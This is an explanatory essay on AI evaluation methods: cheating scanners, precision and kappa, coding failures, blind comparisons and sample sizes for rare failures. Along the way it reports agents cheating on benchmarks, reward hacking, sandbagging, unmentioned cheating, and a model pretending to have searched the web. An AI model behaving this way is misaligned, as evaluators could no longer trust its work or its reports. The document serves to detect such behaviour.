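CAISI's scanner for cheating has a longer prompt. It lists the known ways to cheat on each benchmark, with examples of what does and does not count, and has an "other" category for anything new. It also includes the intended solution, because without it the models often misclassified legitimate solutions as shortcuts. Several models read each transcript, cite the relevant messages and give a confidence score from 1 to 10. CAISI reports a detection if the average score is at least 5. While developing the rubric, CAISI preferred "overzealous"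 models, such as ones that flagged any use of internet search. As its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* explains, staff could remove false alarms later, but might never learn about a kind of behaviour that the models had missed.

A scanner can read a transcript whole or in pieces. In its capture-the-flag study, UK AISI got more reliable results by showing the model one message at a time and asking whether the message contained a given statement, such as "The task can't be solved with the information provided". Checking 90 failed attempts for one statement cost about £30. At that rate, checking all 6,390 transcripts would have cost roughly £2,100 per statement, though probably less because successful attempts tended to be shorter.

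Before relying on a scanner, the team needs to compare its labels with human ones. Dubois and colleagues say people should ideally label the transcripts without seeing the scanner's answers. The sample must include transcripts the scanner did not flag, since only these can show what it missed. The comparison can also expose a gap in the definition of a behavior. During their own review, Dubois and colleagues noticed agents that had abandoned a task by claiming it was unsolvable, and they added this to their definition of task avoidance. They advise repeating the whole check whenever the scanner switches to a different model.

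The team can then run the scanner on every transcript and have people read what it flags. CAISI did this for every case of successful cheating it reported. UK AISI says it also manually reviews transcripts for all the capability evaluations it publishes.

### Why most of the flags can be wrong

People who check flagged transcripts want to know the scanner's precision, the share of its flags that are correct. A scanner can have high recall, finding most of the real failures, and still have low precision if the failure is rare.

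METR (2025) tested model-based scanners on MALT, its collection of agent transcripts labelled for behaviour such as reward hacking (getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task). The best scanners caught 80% to 90% of the bad transcripts at a threshold where they wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless ones.

Suppose a developer has 10,000 transcripts, and the agent cheated in 100 of them. A scanner with 90% recall flags 90 of those 100. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900, that adds 495 flags. Only 90 of the 585 flags are correct, so the scanner's precision is about 15%.

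In general, if p is the prevalence, r the recall and f the share of harmless transcripts that the scanner wrongly flags:

precision = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

The same scanner gives very different results as the prevalence changes:

| Prevalence of cheating | Cheats in 10,000 transcripts | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3,000 | 2,700 | 350 | 89% |
| 1% | 100 | 90 | 495 | 15% |
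| 0.3% | 30 | 27 | about 499 | 5% |

Mohl and colleagues ran into this problem when they wrote scanners for four kinds of benchmark flaw, including tool failures, in which an agent fails because something in its environment is broken. Their GPT-5.4 scanner had an estimated recall of 74% for tool failures and correctly cleared 89% of the transcripts that had none, but its precision was only 16%. These figures imply that roughly 3% of the transcripts contained a tool failure.

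A scanner with low precision can still be useful. In the example with 100 cheats, a person who read the 585 flagged transcripts would see 90 of the 100 cheats, while someone who read 585 randomly chosen transcripts would see about 6. But reporting 585 cases of cheating, or marking all those attempts as failures without reading them, would be a serious mistake. METR considers its scanners useful where people have time to review some false alarms, but sees significant room for improvement where they can accept only very few.

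### How well do scanners agree with people?

Raw agreement can mislead when a behaviour is rare. Two readers who each flagged a random 10% of transcripts would agree on 82% of them, mainly because both would leave most of them unflagged. Researchers therefore often use Cohen's kappa, which is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus the chance agreement. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If two readers each flagged 10% of transcripts and agreed on 91% of them, their kappa would be 0.5.

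In some recent studies, automated graders agreed well with people. For *ClawTrack* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 50 steps of agents' work on four qualities, such as whether the agent had checked its results. Its kappa with the average scores of three experts was 0.85, close to the 0.87 among the experts. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) compared graders with human annotators on several aspects of agents' planning and action, and reported kappas from 0.64 to 0.86 on its development set.

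Other results are poor. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) used an open model, GPT-OSS-120B, to label what an agent was doing at each of 56 steps. The model's kappa with a human annotator was 0.22 for planning and 0.14 for reasoning. It labeled planning in 22 steps, while the annotator did so in 11. With only one annotator, it is hard to know which labels were more accurate.

The difficulty of the question probably explains much of this spread. Refusals are fairly easy to recognise once defined, and Dubois and colleagues' scanner had an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.998 on 400 transcripts. Tool failures are harder to recognise. For example, the designers of one benchmark that Mohl and colleagues used left out software packages on purpose so that the agent has to install them. GPT-5.4 often flagged the resulting errors as tool failures, while Claude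 Sonnet 4.6 correctly recognised them as part of the task. The two models' agreement with people, measured by a kappa that penalises larger disagreements more, ranged from 0.15 for Sonnet on tool failures to 0.75 for GPT-5.4 on tasks that were easy to guess. Mohl and colleagues did little to optimise their scanners and regard these results as a lower bound.

Precision is much easier to measure than recall, and some studies measure only precision. For the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), people checked flags on three benchmarks and confirmed between 87% and 100% of them. They did not look for failures the software had missed, because that is much harder in long transcripts. Mohl and colleagues had people read both flagged and unflagged transcripts from each benchmark, then corrected for having oversampled the flagged ones. They estimated recall for tool failures at 74%, but their readers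 confirmed only ten such failures, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 100%. Mohl and colleagues recommend about 100 confirmed cases for a useful estimate, which would mean screening about 1,000 transcripts if the flaw affected 10% of them.

The human labels have weaknesses too. The people who labelled the test set for Mohl and colleagues could see what the scanners had written, which may have biased their labels towards the scanners' and inflated the measured agreement. METR found its natural examples of reward hacking through suspicious scores, keyword searches and some automated classification, followed by manual review. The collection excludes any cheating that these methods missed, so the recall of 80% to 90% may not apply to it.

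### What a scanner is likely to miss

The best argument for scanners is coverage. A scanner can apply the same definition to the ten-thousandth transcript as to the first, while a person's attention may fade after hours of reading. It can also find things a random sample would probably miss. In one SWE-bench Verified transcript, Mohl and colleagues' scanner caught an agent that had found the official fix in the project's history and copied it exactly, including the explanatory comment.

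Models also miss things, however. Kouremetis and colleagues first had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read every transcript, and found that it overlooked signs of cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages. For example, it missed a command at step 200 that searched the computer for files with "flag" in their names. They added a simple text search that marked anything suspicious, asked the model to reconsider where the two disagreed, and had a person settle the remaining disagreements. The text search could not take context into account, but transcript length did not affect it.

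A more basic limitation is that a scanner mostly finds what someone has already described. UK AISI's readers noticed A1's emotional language before anyone wrote a scanner for it, and the scanner then found emotional or idiomatic language in about 30% of the model's messages. Agents may also change their methods. When Kouremetis and colleagues gave agents their strictest warning against cheating, the agents cheated less, but the remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards looking for answers in the test environment. A scanner that looked only for web searches would have overstated the warning's effect.

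An "other" category helps with this, as does asking a model an open question about a transcript, such as why the agent failed. Anthropic has models summarise its training transcripts, and OpenAI has an automated audit. Broad questions can point a person to something unexpected, but their recall is hard to measure because nobody has a list of the surprises in the data.

Scanners may also share blind spots with the models whose work they read. Dubois and colleagues warn that graders sometimes favour their own outputs or those of similar models. In UK AISI's study of cheating, when asked about their actions, models that had tried to cheat called them wrong less than half the time. If a model regards a shortcut as acceptable, a closely related model may well let it pass when grading. UK AISI's result does not test this directly, since it concerns models describing their own actions.

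Using models from different developers should reduce the problem. Mohl and colleagues' two scanners made quite different mistakes. In a simulated customer service conversation, a customer asked which order contained a tablet, and the reply gave the order number. GPT-5.4 treated this as a serious leak of the answer, while Sonnet treated it as normal because a customer would rely on the service agent for order numbers. When the scanners checked for improper access to the answer, 39% of GPT-5.4's flags and 62% of Sonnet's were correct. Accepting a flag from either model found 75% of the real cases, compared with 70% for GPT-5.4 alone and 42% for Sonnet alone, but only 37% of the combined flags were correct. A second model also can't correct a mistake that both make, and both wrongly flagged almost every transcript from CVE-Bench, where agents are supposed to look for hidden information.

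Some transcripts contain too little evidence for any reader to judge the agent's behaviour. In one CVE-Bench transcript, the agent used a program's secret key without looking it up, apparently because it had memorised the key in training. Both scanners detected this, but neither they nor the human grader could determine whether it was cheating. The agent's visible reasoning often doesn't help. UK AISI found that models frequently cheated without mentioning it there. METR found that access to the reasoning made little difference in detecting reward hacking, which usually shows in the agent's code, but was crucial for detecting sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance.

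A developer preparing a release should therefore run scanners on every transcript for the failures it already knows about, and have people confirm the flags before changing any scores. It should also have people read a random sample of the transcripts that no scanner flagged, including both passing and failing runs. Any failures they find will show how much the scanners are missing, and the developer can write new scanners for the unfamiliar ones.

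## How does a reader's impression become a finding?

Suppose someone reads 200 outputs from a new model and reports that it "sounds colder". Her colleagues can't check this because they don't know which outputs she means, whether they would judge them the same way, or whether the old model was any warmer. To turn the impression into a finding, she writes free notes on the outputs, groups the notes into named types of failure, and defines the types that matter. Other people then label a fresh sample using her definitions before anyone counts the failures.

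### From loose notes to named failures

Husain and Shankar adapt the early steps from qualitative research. In open coding, a person who knows the subject reads each record and describes whatever is wrong with it in their own words. For long transcripts, they suggest noting only the first failure to start, because an early mistake can cause the later ones. In axial coding, which they consider the most important step, the reader groups similar notes into named categories and counts the failures in each.

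A reader of the shop model's answers might note "gushing opening", "congratulates a customer on a lost parcel" and "promised a refund by Friday". She could group the first two under "misplaced praise", but the third belongs under something like "invented policy". A category called "bad tone" would be too broad, because flattery and curtness would need different fixes.

Husain and Shankar advise people to annotate at least 30 records themselves before seeing any suggestions from a model. After that, a model can search the rest of a varied pool of about 100 for likely examples of the same failures, and the person accepts or rejects each one. The person stops when new records no longer reveal new types of failure or change the existing ones. The tallies from such a pool are a poor measure of how common each failure is, because the model searched specifically for failures.

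Ideally, one person, a "benevolent dictator", does the annotation. This works well for deciding what counts as a failure, but other people can check the count only if they can apply the definition too, so it has to settle borderline cases in writing. A definition of "misplaced praise" might include "What a wonderful question!", exclude "Thanks for letting us know", and rule on "Good question". *LLJ Cards* (2026) is a template for people who use models as judges to record the concept they want to measure, the criteria that stand for it, and how they validated any new criteria. A human labeller needs the same information.

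### Why the count needs a fresh sample

What a reader notices in a sample depends partly on luck. Suppose a model has 50 harmless habits, each appearing in 5% of its outputs. In 200 outputs, each habit would appear about 10 times on average, but the most frequent of the 50 would typically appear 17 or 18 times, in nearly 9% of the sample. The reader is most likely to notice that one. In 200 new outputs, it would probably appear only about 10 times. If the developer had adjusted the model in the meantime, the developer might think the adjustment had caused the drop.

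The fresh sample needs new prompts as well as new outputs, because two answers to the same prompt can be very similar. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) splits its data by prompt for this reason, so that no prompt is used both to propose a difference and to test it.

Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, measured how often unconfirmed patterns are wrong when models find them. They had models search for habits in other models, such as writing longer recipes for certain dishes in French than in English, and then tried to reproduce each reported habit with 100 new queries. When the searching model relied on its own judgment, the false discovery rate (the expected share of reported patterns that are not real) was about 40% or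 higher for every method they tried.

Reserving half of the queries for a statistical test lowered the rate to about the 10% target, but the methods then found 36% fewer real patterns on average for the same number of queries. Madras and colleagues recovered some of this loss with a procedure that sets the standard of evidence according to how many patterns it has actually tested. A careful human reader may do better than these models, but she also generalises from examples that caught her eye.

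### Standards that change while people read

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) found in *Who Validates the Validators?* that people have trouble writing definitions before they read the outputs. They recruited nine practitioners who had built products with language models and gave each up to 40 minutes with EvalGen, a tool for writing automatic checks. The outputs came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was asked to pick out and describe up to three well-known entities from each of 100 tweets, without extracting hashtags. Participants chose criteria, marked outputs as good or bad, and thought aloud. EvalGen used their marks to select among checks that GPT-4 had written.

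The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs but worked out those criteria by grading, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. For example, two people first failed any output that contained an entity that wasn't a proper noun, but later wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. Another started to wonder whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet had said "#Nike". One participant twice marked an output as bad just to be consistent with earlier marks.

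A benchmark's criteria are usually fixed before anyone has seen the new model's outputs. Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can settle the criteria completely beforehand, and that changing the prompt or model can mean revising them again. This matters a lot for tone, though hardly at all for a sum with one right answer. A test of tone written with the old model in mind may miss whatever is new about the next one.

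The evidence comes from nine experienced people doing one small task, and the study did not measure how much their grades would have changed. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, but their sessions were too short to tell.

The proper nouns example also shows the danger of changing criteria while reading. Readers have learned something when they add a criterion after seeing a new kind of failure, but if they relax "all" to "most" because the model keeps breaking the rule, they may simply be getting used to the fault. Readers should let their criteria change during the first reading, settle them before the fresh sample, and apply the same version to both models. If a criterion turns out to be wrong, they can change it and relabel everything.

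Later work suggests that some of the movement is inconsistency. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The average score rose by 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 10, which could easily be chance. Individual scores moved much more, with an intraclass correlation of 0.59, where 1 means the repeated ratings match perfectly. The researchers gave criteria such as originality and clarity roughly the same weight in their overall judgment both times. Zhang and colleagues also used the first ratings to tune a system that chose ideas for the second round, but the apparent improvement vanished once they corrected for each person's change in score on the repeated idea.

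Broad questions probably make this worse. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who evaluated chatbots' answers on many criteria merged the criteria into a few overall impressions and relied on surface cues such as length and number of references. They still disagreed after the researchers simplified the task.

*Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) points out that many evaluation tools still require users to state their criteria at the start. In *Automating Error Analysis*, Husain (2026) describes one that instead updates the list of failures while a person annotates. It also checks earlier records for each new pattern, which helps a reader who first recognises a habit at output 40, after passing several examples of it.

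### Comparing old and new without knowing which is which

A reader who knows that the developer has just trained a model not to flatter will expect it to sound colder, and may judge it colder for that reason. Blind side-by-side reading hides which model wrote each answer. Staff give the same prompts to the model and the one it is being compared with, then show the reader each pair of answers in random order, without names. She says which answer is colder or calls a tie, and a colleague keeps the record of which model wrote which until she has finished. *So What's the Vibe?* (Dunlap, 2026) includes a public version, in which people chat with two anonymous models at once and vote for the response they prefer.

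If the models were equally cold, the reader would pick the new one about half the time. Suppose she reads 100 pairs, calls 10 of them ties, and picks the new model in 60 of the other 90. Chance alone would produce a split that uneven only about twice in a thousand tries. A split of 50 to 40 could easily happen by chance.

It helps to mix in some pairs where the old model wrote both answers. If the reader sees a clear difference in these pairs as often as in the others, she is reacting to ordinary variation. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, who found that the same version's answers disagreed 2.8% and 7.0% of the time when they asked again.

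Blinding is imperfect because models have recognisable habits. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and found tables in 0.7% of the stable version's responses but 13.9% of the preview's. A reader who noticed this could usually tell that an answer with a table came from the preview. Asking her at the end to guess which answers came from the new model gives an idea of how well the blinding worked.

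Side-by-side reading can also make a small difference look more important than it would be to a user, who normally sees only one answer. And it won't expose a fault that both versions share, such as the flattery already present in GPT-4o before April 2025.

### From "sounds colder" to a number

Suppose the shop's developer removes the flattering openings, and a reader finds the new version colder. Her notes include "straight to the policy", "no sorry" and "ignores that the parcel was a birthday present". Most of them concern customers with a problem, so she defines an answer as cold if the customer has reported a problem and the answer doesn't acknowledge the trouble it caused. "I'm sorry about the delay" and "That shouldn't have happened" count as acknowledgement, but "Thank you for contacting us" does not. "I understand that you would like a refund" is borderline, and she decides not to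 count it because it only repeats the request.

She collects 400 new messages in which customers report a problem and has both versions answer each one. Two labellers, Ana and Ben, separately read all 800 answers in shuffled order, without knowing which version wrote them.

| | Ben: cold | Ben: not cold |
|---|---|---|
| Ana: cold | 160 | 56 |
| Ana: not cold | 40 | 544 |

They agree on 704 of the 800 answers, or 88%. Cohen's kappa corrects this figure for chance agreement. Ana called 27% of the answers cold and Ben called 25% cold. At those rates, they would both say "cold" by chance for 0.27 × 0.25 = 6.75% of the answers and both say "not cold" for 0.73 × 0.75 = 54.75%, which makes 61.5% in total. So their kappa is:

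κ = (0.88 − 0.615) / (1 − 0.615) ≈ 0.69

By a common rule of thumb, a kappa above 0.6 is substantial agreement, so Ana and Ben go on to discuss the 96 disputed answers, still without knowing which version produced them, and settle on a label for each. If kappa had been 0.3, they would have had to find out why they disagreed, improve the definition and label another fresh sample.

The final count is 72 cold answers out of 400 for the old version (18%) and 124 out of 400 for the new one (31%), a difference of 13 percentage points. The usual 95% margin of error for a difference between two shares is:

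1.96 × √(0.18 × 0.82 / 400 + 0.31 × 0.69 / 400) ≈ 0.059

So the new version gives cold answers more often by 13 percentage points, plus or minus about 6. Because both versions answered the same messages, comparing their answers in pairs would probably give a slightly smaller margin. Neither margin accounts for labelling mistakes or for any difference between the 400 messages and what customers will write next month.

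The result is narrower than the original impression. Some of the coldness the reader noticed may have come from short sentences or a missing greeting, which the definition doesn't cover. If the developer adds an apology and the reader still finds the model cold, she needs to go back to her notes.

### Software that describes the differences

Someone has to notice a difference before anyone can define it. Several tools use a language model for this first step. The model compares two sets of outputs and describes how they differ, and the tool then checks those descriptions on outputs that were not used to produce them.

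*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-4o to read small batches of prompts with an answer from each model and propose traits on which the answers differ, such as a scale from formal to friendly. Two cheaper models then judge which answer in a new pair is further along each scale. They judge every pair twice, once in each order, and a verdict that changes with the order counts as a tie. VibeCheck drops a trait if the judges' agreement (kappa) is below 0.2 or if the trait barely separates the models. It then looks for further traits in the pairs it has misclassified.

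Dunlap and colleagues compared Llama-3-70B with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on real conversations, and found Llama friendlier, funnier and less inclined to comment on ethics. Using the traits it found, their tool identified which model had written an answer 80% of the time, compared with 72% using a list of ten common traits drawn up beforehand. It correctly predicted which answer users preferred 61% of the time, about the same as with the prepared list and not far above the 50% expected by chance. The tool was therefore better at telling the models apart than at explaining what users liked. Agreement between the judges, measured by kappa, was 0.51 for tone but only 0.32 for the use of personal pronouns, which is surprisingly low for something a simple program could count.

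Dunlap and colleagues also tested whether VibeCheck could find the differences between ChatGPT's answers and human ones that 200 annotators had helped to identify. It found most of them but missed that ChatGPT may make up facts, which is probably the difference a developer would most want to know about.

In *Report Cards*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet summarize each model's strengths and weaknesses in a subject. To test the summaries, another model read two of them, along with both models' answers to three questions, and tried to match each summary to the right model's answers. It succeeded 75% of the time for high school mathematics, compared with 72% for assuming that the stronger model would do better on the quiz. On questions about AI risk, a few sample answers worked better than the summaries, with 90% against 74% on one set, partly because the models had distinctive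 phrases that the summaries were meant to ignore. Eighteen volunteers rated the summaries above 4 out of 5 on average for clarity, relevance and informativeness, but models' ratings agreed with theirs only weakly to moderately. Such summaries could help someone choose a model for physics homework, but they are a poor way to catch a new verbal habit.

Newer tools have stricter tests or cost less to run. Pope and colleagues show a model 20 pairs of answers and have it describe the difference. A second model then sees single answers from new prompts, without being told their source, and scores how well each fits the description. The researchers correct for the number of descriptions tested. When they secretly gave one model a personality, the tool described that personality correctly in every run. It also found unintended side effects of making ten small factual edits to a model, including one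 about the capital of Albania. The edited model brought Albania and the USSR into unrelated answers and described entertainers as politicians. A conventional test with yes-or-no questions about personality had shown almost no change.

The tool can also find no differences that pass the test, which is reassuring. Pope and colleagues compared a model with a version trained to forget Harry Potter, and none of the 135 differences proposed from personality questions passed. With prompts that asked the models to complete factual statements, about 10 of 50 did. They warn that a description can pass even if part of it is false, because it often combines several traits. A person would still have to separate the traits and define each one before counting.

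Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, have a model read each text and use a network to break down the model's internal activity into thousands of labelled features, such as "mentions of dogs". Comparing two sets of outputs by counting their features cost two to eight times less than having language models describe the differences, and it found larger differences. For example, Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions more often than nine other models. Kempf and colleagues later found that an improved language-model method did about as well. It tended to describe behaviour ("uses tables to present organized and structured information"), while the feature method pointed to the characters that make up a table. A reader who wants to know what has changed can more easily turn the behavioural description into a definition.

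Kempf and colleagues also tested both methods on a model trained to assume that its user was a woman. Neither method found the assumption in responses to 1,000 ordinary prompts. They later found that few of the prompts gave the model an occasion to reveal the assumption, and that the model rarely revealed it even on those. A human reading the same responses would probably have missed it too, so a developer who suspects a particular fault should add prompts that would bring it out.

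## How many outputs must be read to find a rare failure?

A reader can only notice a failure that appears in her sample. The shop model's flattering opening, which appears in 15% of outputs, would turn up in almost any sample of 20. But if one in every 1,000 outputs also contains a promise of a refund that the shop does not offer, someone who reads 200 outputs will probably not see one.

### The chance of seeing at least one failure

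Let p be the prevalence of a failure and n the number of outputs. If each output fails with probability p, regardless of the others, then an output is free of the failure with probability 1 − p, and all n are free of it with probability (1 − p)^n. So:

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)^n

For the false refunds, p is 0.001, so the chance of seeing at least one is about 18% in 200 outputs and 63% in 1,000. Samples of 1,000 contain one on average, but some contain two or three, and 37% contain none.

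If each output independently has probability p of containing the failure, the chance of finding no failures in n outputs is (1 − p)^n. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, a reader needs this to be no more than 0.05, so n must be at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

| Prevalence | Outputs needed for a 95% chance | Reading time at a minute each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | 50 hours |
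| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | 5,000 hours |

The same numbers come up in medicine. According to *Rare adverse events in clinical trials* (Onakpoya, 2017), a trial needs 3,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing a side effect that affects 1 in 1,000. Most medicines reach the market after studies of relatively few people, so doctors often discover the rarer side effects only afterwards.

### What a clean sample rules out

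The same formula can be used to estimate how common failures could still be when the reader finds none in n outputs. The highest prevalence that would still give a clean sample 5% of the time satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is close to −3, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons for n above 30, because some surgeons were claiming that their operations had no complications.

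By this rule, 1,000 clean outputs are still consistent with a prevalence of 0.3%. At that rate, a model that gives a million responses a day could fail 3,000 times a day. The true number may be far lower, or zero, since 3/n is an upper bound, not an estimate. The 95% means that if the prevalence were 0.3% or more, at most 5% of such samples would be clean. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the prevalence is below 0.3%, because that probability would also depend on what the developer already knew about the model.

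A clean sample can also be weak evidence that a fix has worked. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares the chance of a clean result if a harm's rate is unchanged with the chance if the developer has halved it. With 520 prompts and an old rate of 1 in 1,000, those chances are 59% and 77%, so a clean result hardly helps to tell the two cases apart. With an old rate of 1 in 100, they are about 0.5% and 7%, so a clean result favours the improvement by nearly 14 to 1.

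### Allowing for the reader's mistakes

So far the reader has noticed every failure in front of her. If her recall is s, an output contains the failure and she notices it with probability p × s, so the formula becomes:

chance of noticing at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p × s)^n

According to a review by Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024), vets use the same formula to judge whether a region is free of a cattle disease, with the sensitivity of their test in place of recall. They usually assume false alarms are not a problem because someone investigates every positive result. This assumption is reasonable for false refunds, which a colleague can check against the shop's policy, but less so for complaints about tone.

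With a recall of 80%, the reader needs about 3,750 outputs instead of 3,000 to find the false refunds, and 1,000 clean outputs still allow a prevalence as high as 0.375%. For a given prevalence, the chance of finding a failure depends on n × s, the number of outputs times the recall, so faster reading can be worth some loss of recall. Skimming 3,000 outputs with a recall of 40% gives a better chance of finding a rare failure than carefully reading 1,000 with a recall of 90%. But if the failure is in a part of the answer that she never reads, her recall is zero and reading more outputs won't help.

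The formula also suggests that two readers are more likely to find a rare failure if they read different outputs. If two people with a recall of 50% read the same 1,000 outputs and miss things independently, together they notice 75% of the failures, which is as good as one perfect reader with 750 outputs. If they each read a different 1,000, they do as well as a perfect reader with 1,000. Some overlap is still useful because it shows how much each person misses.

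### When one example is not enough

A false refund is plainly wrong the first time anyone sees it. A single mention of a goblin is easy to dismiss, and a reader may only recognise the habit after several. The chance that a sample contains at least k instances is one minus the chances of exactly 0, 1, and so on up to k − 1:

chance of at least k instances = 1 − Σ C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j), summed over j from 0 to k − 1

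Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j outputs from n. If the reader's recall is imperfect and she has to notice k instances, p × s again replaces p. For rare failures, the answer depends almost entirely on n × p, the average number of instances in the sample.

| Instances needed | Average number in the sample for a 95% chance | Outputs needed at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 3,000 |
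| 2 | 4.7 | 4,700 |
| 3 | 6.3 | 6,300 |
| 10 | 15.7 | 15,700 |

Finding three instances of a failure instead of one takes only about twice as much reading, because a sample large enough to make one instance nearly certain will often contain three.

### OpenAI's threshold for new failures

OpenAI used a calculation of this kind in its study of deployment simulation, in which developers replay real conversations through an unreleased model. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new type of misaligned behaviour in ChatGPT, such as a new way of deceiving users, at or above a certain prevalence. They preregistered the rule for setting that threshold, filing it before they saw the results.

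After the release, they sampled about 700,000 real conversations and ran an automated audit on them. They assumed that there were at most 10 new types of behaviour and that the audit would find any that appeared at least 10 times. They accepted a 5% chance of missing any type at or above the threshold.

The calculation has three steps:

1. Divide the 5% among the 10 possible types, which leaves 0.5% for each. Even if all 10 exist, the chance of missing at least one is then no more than 5%.
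2. Find how common a type must be to have only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than 10 times. The answer is an average of 20 instances in the sample.
3. Divide 20 by 700,000, which gives 2.86 per 100,000.

The rule of three would have given 0.43 per 100,000 for the same sample. Most of the increase comes from requiring 10 instances, which alone raises the threshold to 2.24. Allowing for 10 types adds the rest. Anyone who reads without a fixed question also needs to allow for several types, because the rule of three covers only one type of failure at a time. With up to 10 types and one instance of each needed, the bound would be about 5.3/n instead of 3/n. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) addresses the general problem of bounding the probability of the most common category that has not yet appeared in a sample.

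The audit found no new type, as predicted. A behaviour just below the threshold could still occur about 28 times per million responses. The weakest assumption is that the audit never misses anything that appears 10 times. Williams and colleagues had limited evidence for this, from one fairly common behaviour that the audit would have caught in an earlier model. If the audit detected only half of all instances and needed to detect 10, the threshold would double to about 57 per million.

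People could hardly read this many outputs by hand. At a minute each, 700,000 outputs would take one person about 11,700 hours, or roughly six years. A hundred readers could finish in about three weeks, but they would see only about 20 instances between them of a behaviour at the threshold. Most readers would see none, and hardly any would see two. A reader who saw one might reasonably dismiss it. The readers would find the pattern only if they wrote down even minor oddities and someone compared their notes.

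### A failure with a known rate

The audit would have caught "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues measured this behaviour in GPT-5.4's real use at 35.2 per 100,000 responses, or about 1 in 2,800.

This behaviour would occur about 350 times in a million responses, so a sample of 1,000 outputs would have about a 30% chance of containing a case. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, a reader would need to read about 8,500 outputs, which would take 140 hours. For a 95% chance of seeing at least 10, the reader would need about 45,000. The reader would also need transcripts that include the tool calls, since the final answer may look entirely normal.

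### Many answers to the same few prompts

All of these formulas assume that the outputs are independent. Suppose the shop's staff get their 3,000 outputs by running each of 60 prompts 50 times. False refunds still occur in 1 output in 1,000 overall, but only 1 prompt in 100 can trigger them, perhaps because the customer has to mention a gift. Each of those prompts produces a false refund 10% of the time. With 3,000 different prompts, the reader would have a 95% chance of seeing a false refund. With 60 prompts, there is a 55% chance that none can trigger one, so her overall chance of seeing one drops to about 45%.

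Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

D = 1 + (b − 1) × ρ

Here b is the number of answers per prompt. The intracluster correlation ρ measures how alike answers to the same prompt are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than answers to different prompts, and 1 if they always succeed or fail together. Dividing the number of outputs by D gives roughly the number of independent outputs that would provide the same information. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* works through a survey of brucellosis, an infection that clusters in herds with a ρ of about 0.09. The survey would need 545 cattle if they were independent. With 20 animals from each herd, D is 2.71 and the survey needs 1,477. In the refund example, ρ is about 0.10 and D is about 5.9, so the 3,000 outputs provide only as much information as about 510 independent ones.

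The effect can be large in real evaluations. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) analysed Anthropic models' results on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage. Allowing for this grouping tripled the standard error. He warns that treating several answers to the same question as independent also understates the standard error. In one of his examples, adding a second answer to every question reduces the variance of the average score by a third, whereas doubling the number of questions would halve it.

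Repeating a prompt shows whether an apparently safe one can fail. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five open models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of them when it always chose the most probable token, but with 74% at least once when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each. They also found that an innocent rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so finding no harmful answers to one wording may be weak evidence that another is safe. Someone reading outputs in bulk who has enough prompts should therefore sample one answer to each.

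Published results do not always include the number of independent trials. According to *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), one OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at a single task, and an Anthropic result counted tasks, each attempted 30 times. Readers cannot simply use such counts as n in the formula. If a developer reports a rate of 0% without the number of trials, readers cannot calculate a bound, and the 0% may be a small rate rounded down.

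### Prompts unlike real use

The rule of three bounds a failure's prevalence only on the kind of prompts the reader used. If real users ask different things, the bound may be wrong for their prompts, and a larger sample of the same kind of prompts won't correct it.

Models can fail far more often on prompts chosen to be difficult than in real use. OpenAI selects its "Challenging Prompts" from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. GPT-5.4 produced hateful content on 5.7% of these prompts but in only 0.039% of responses in real use, a difference of about 146 times. The two rates can also move in opposite directions. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the rate of disallowed sexual content fell from 6.6% to 3.9% on the challenging prompts but rose from 0.053% to 0.089% in real use.

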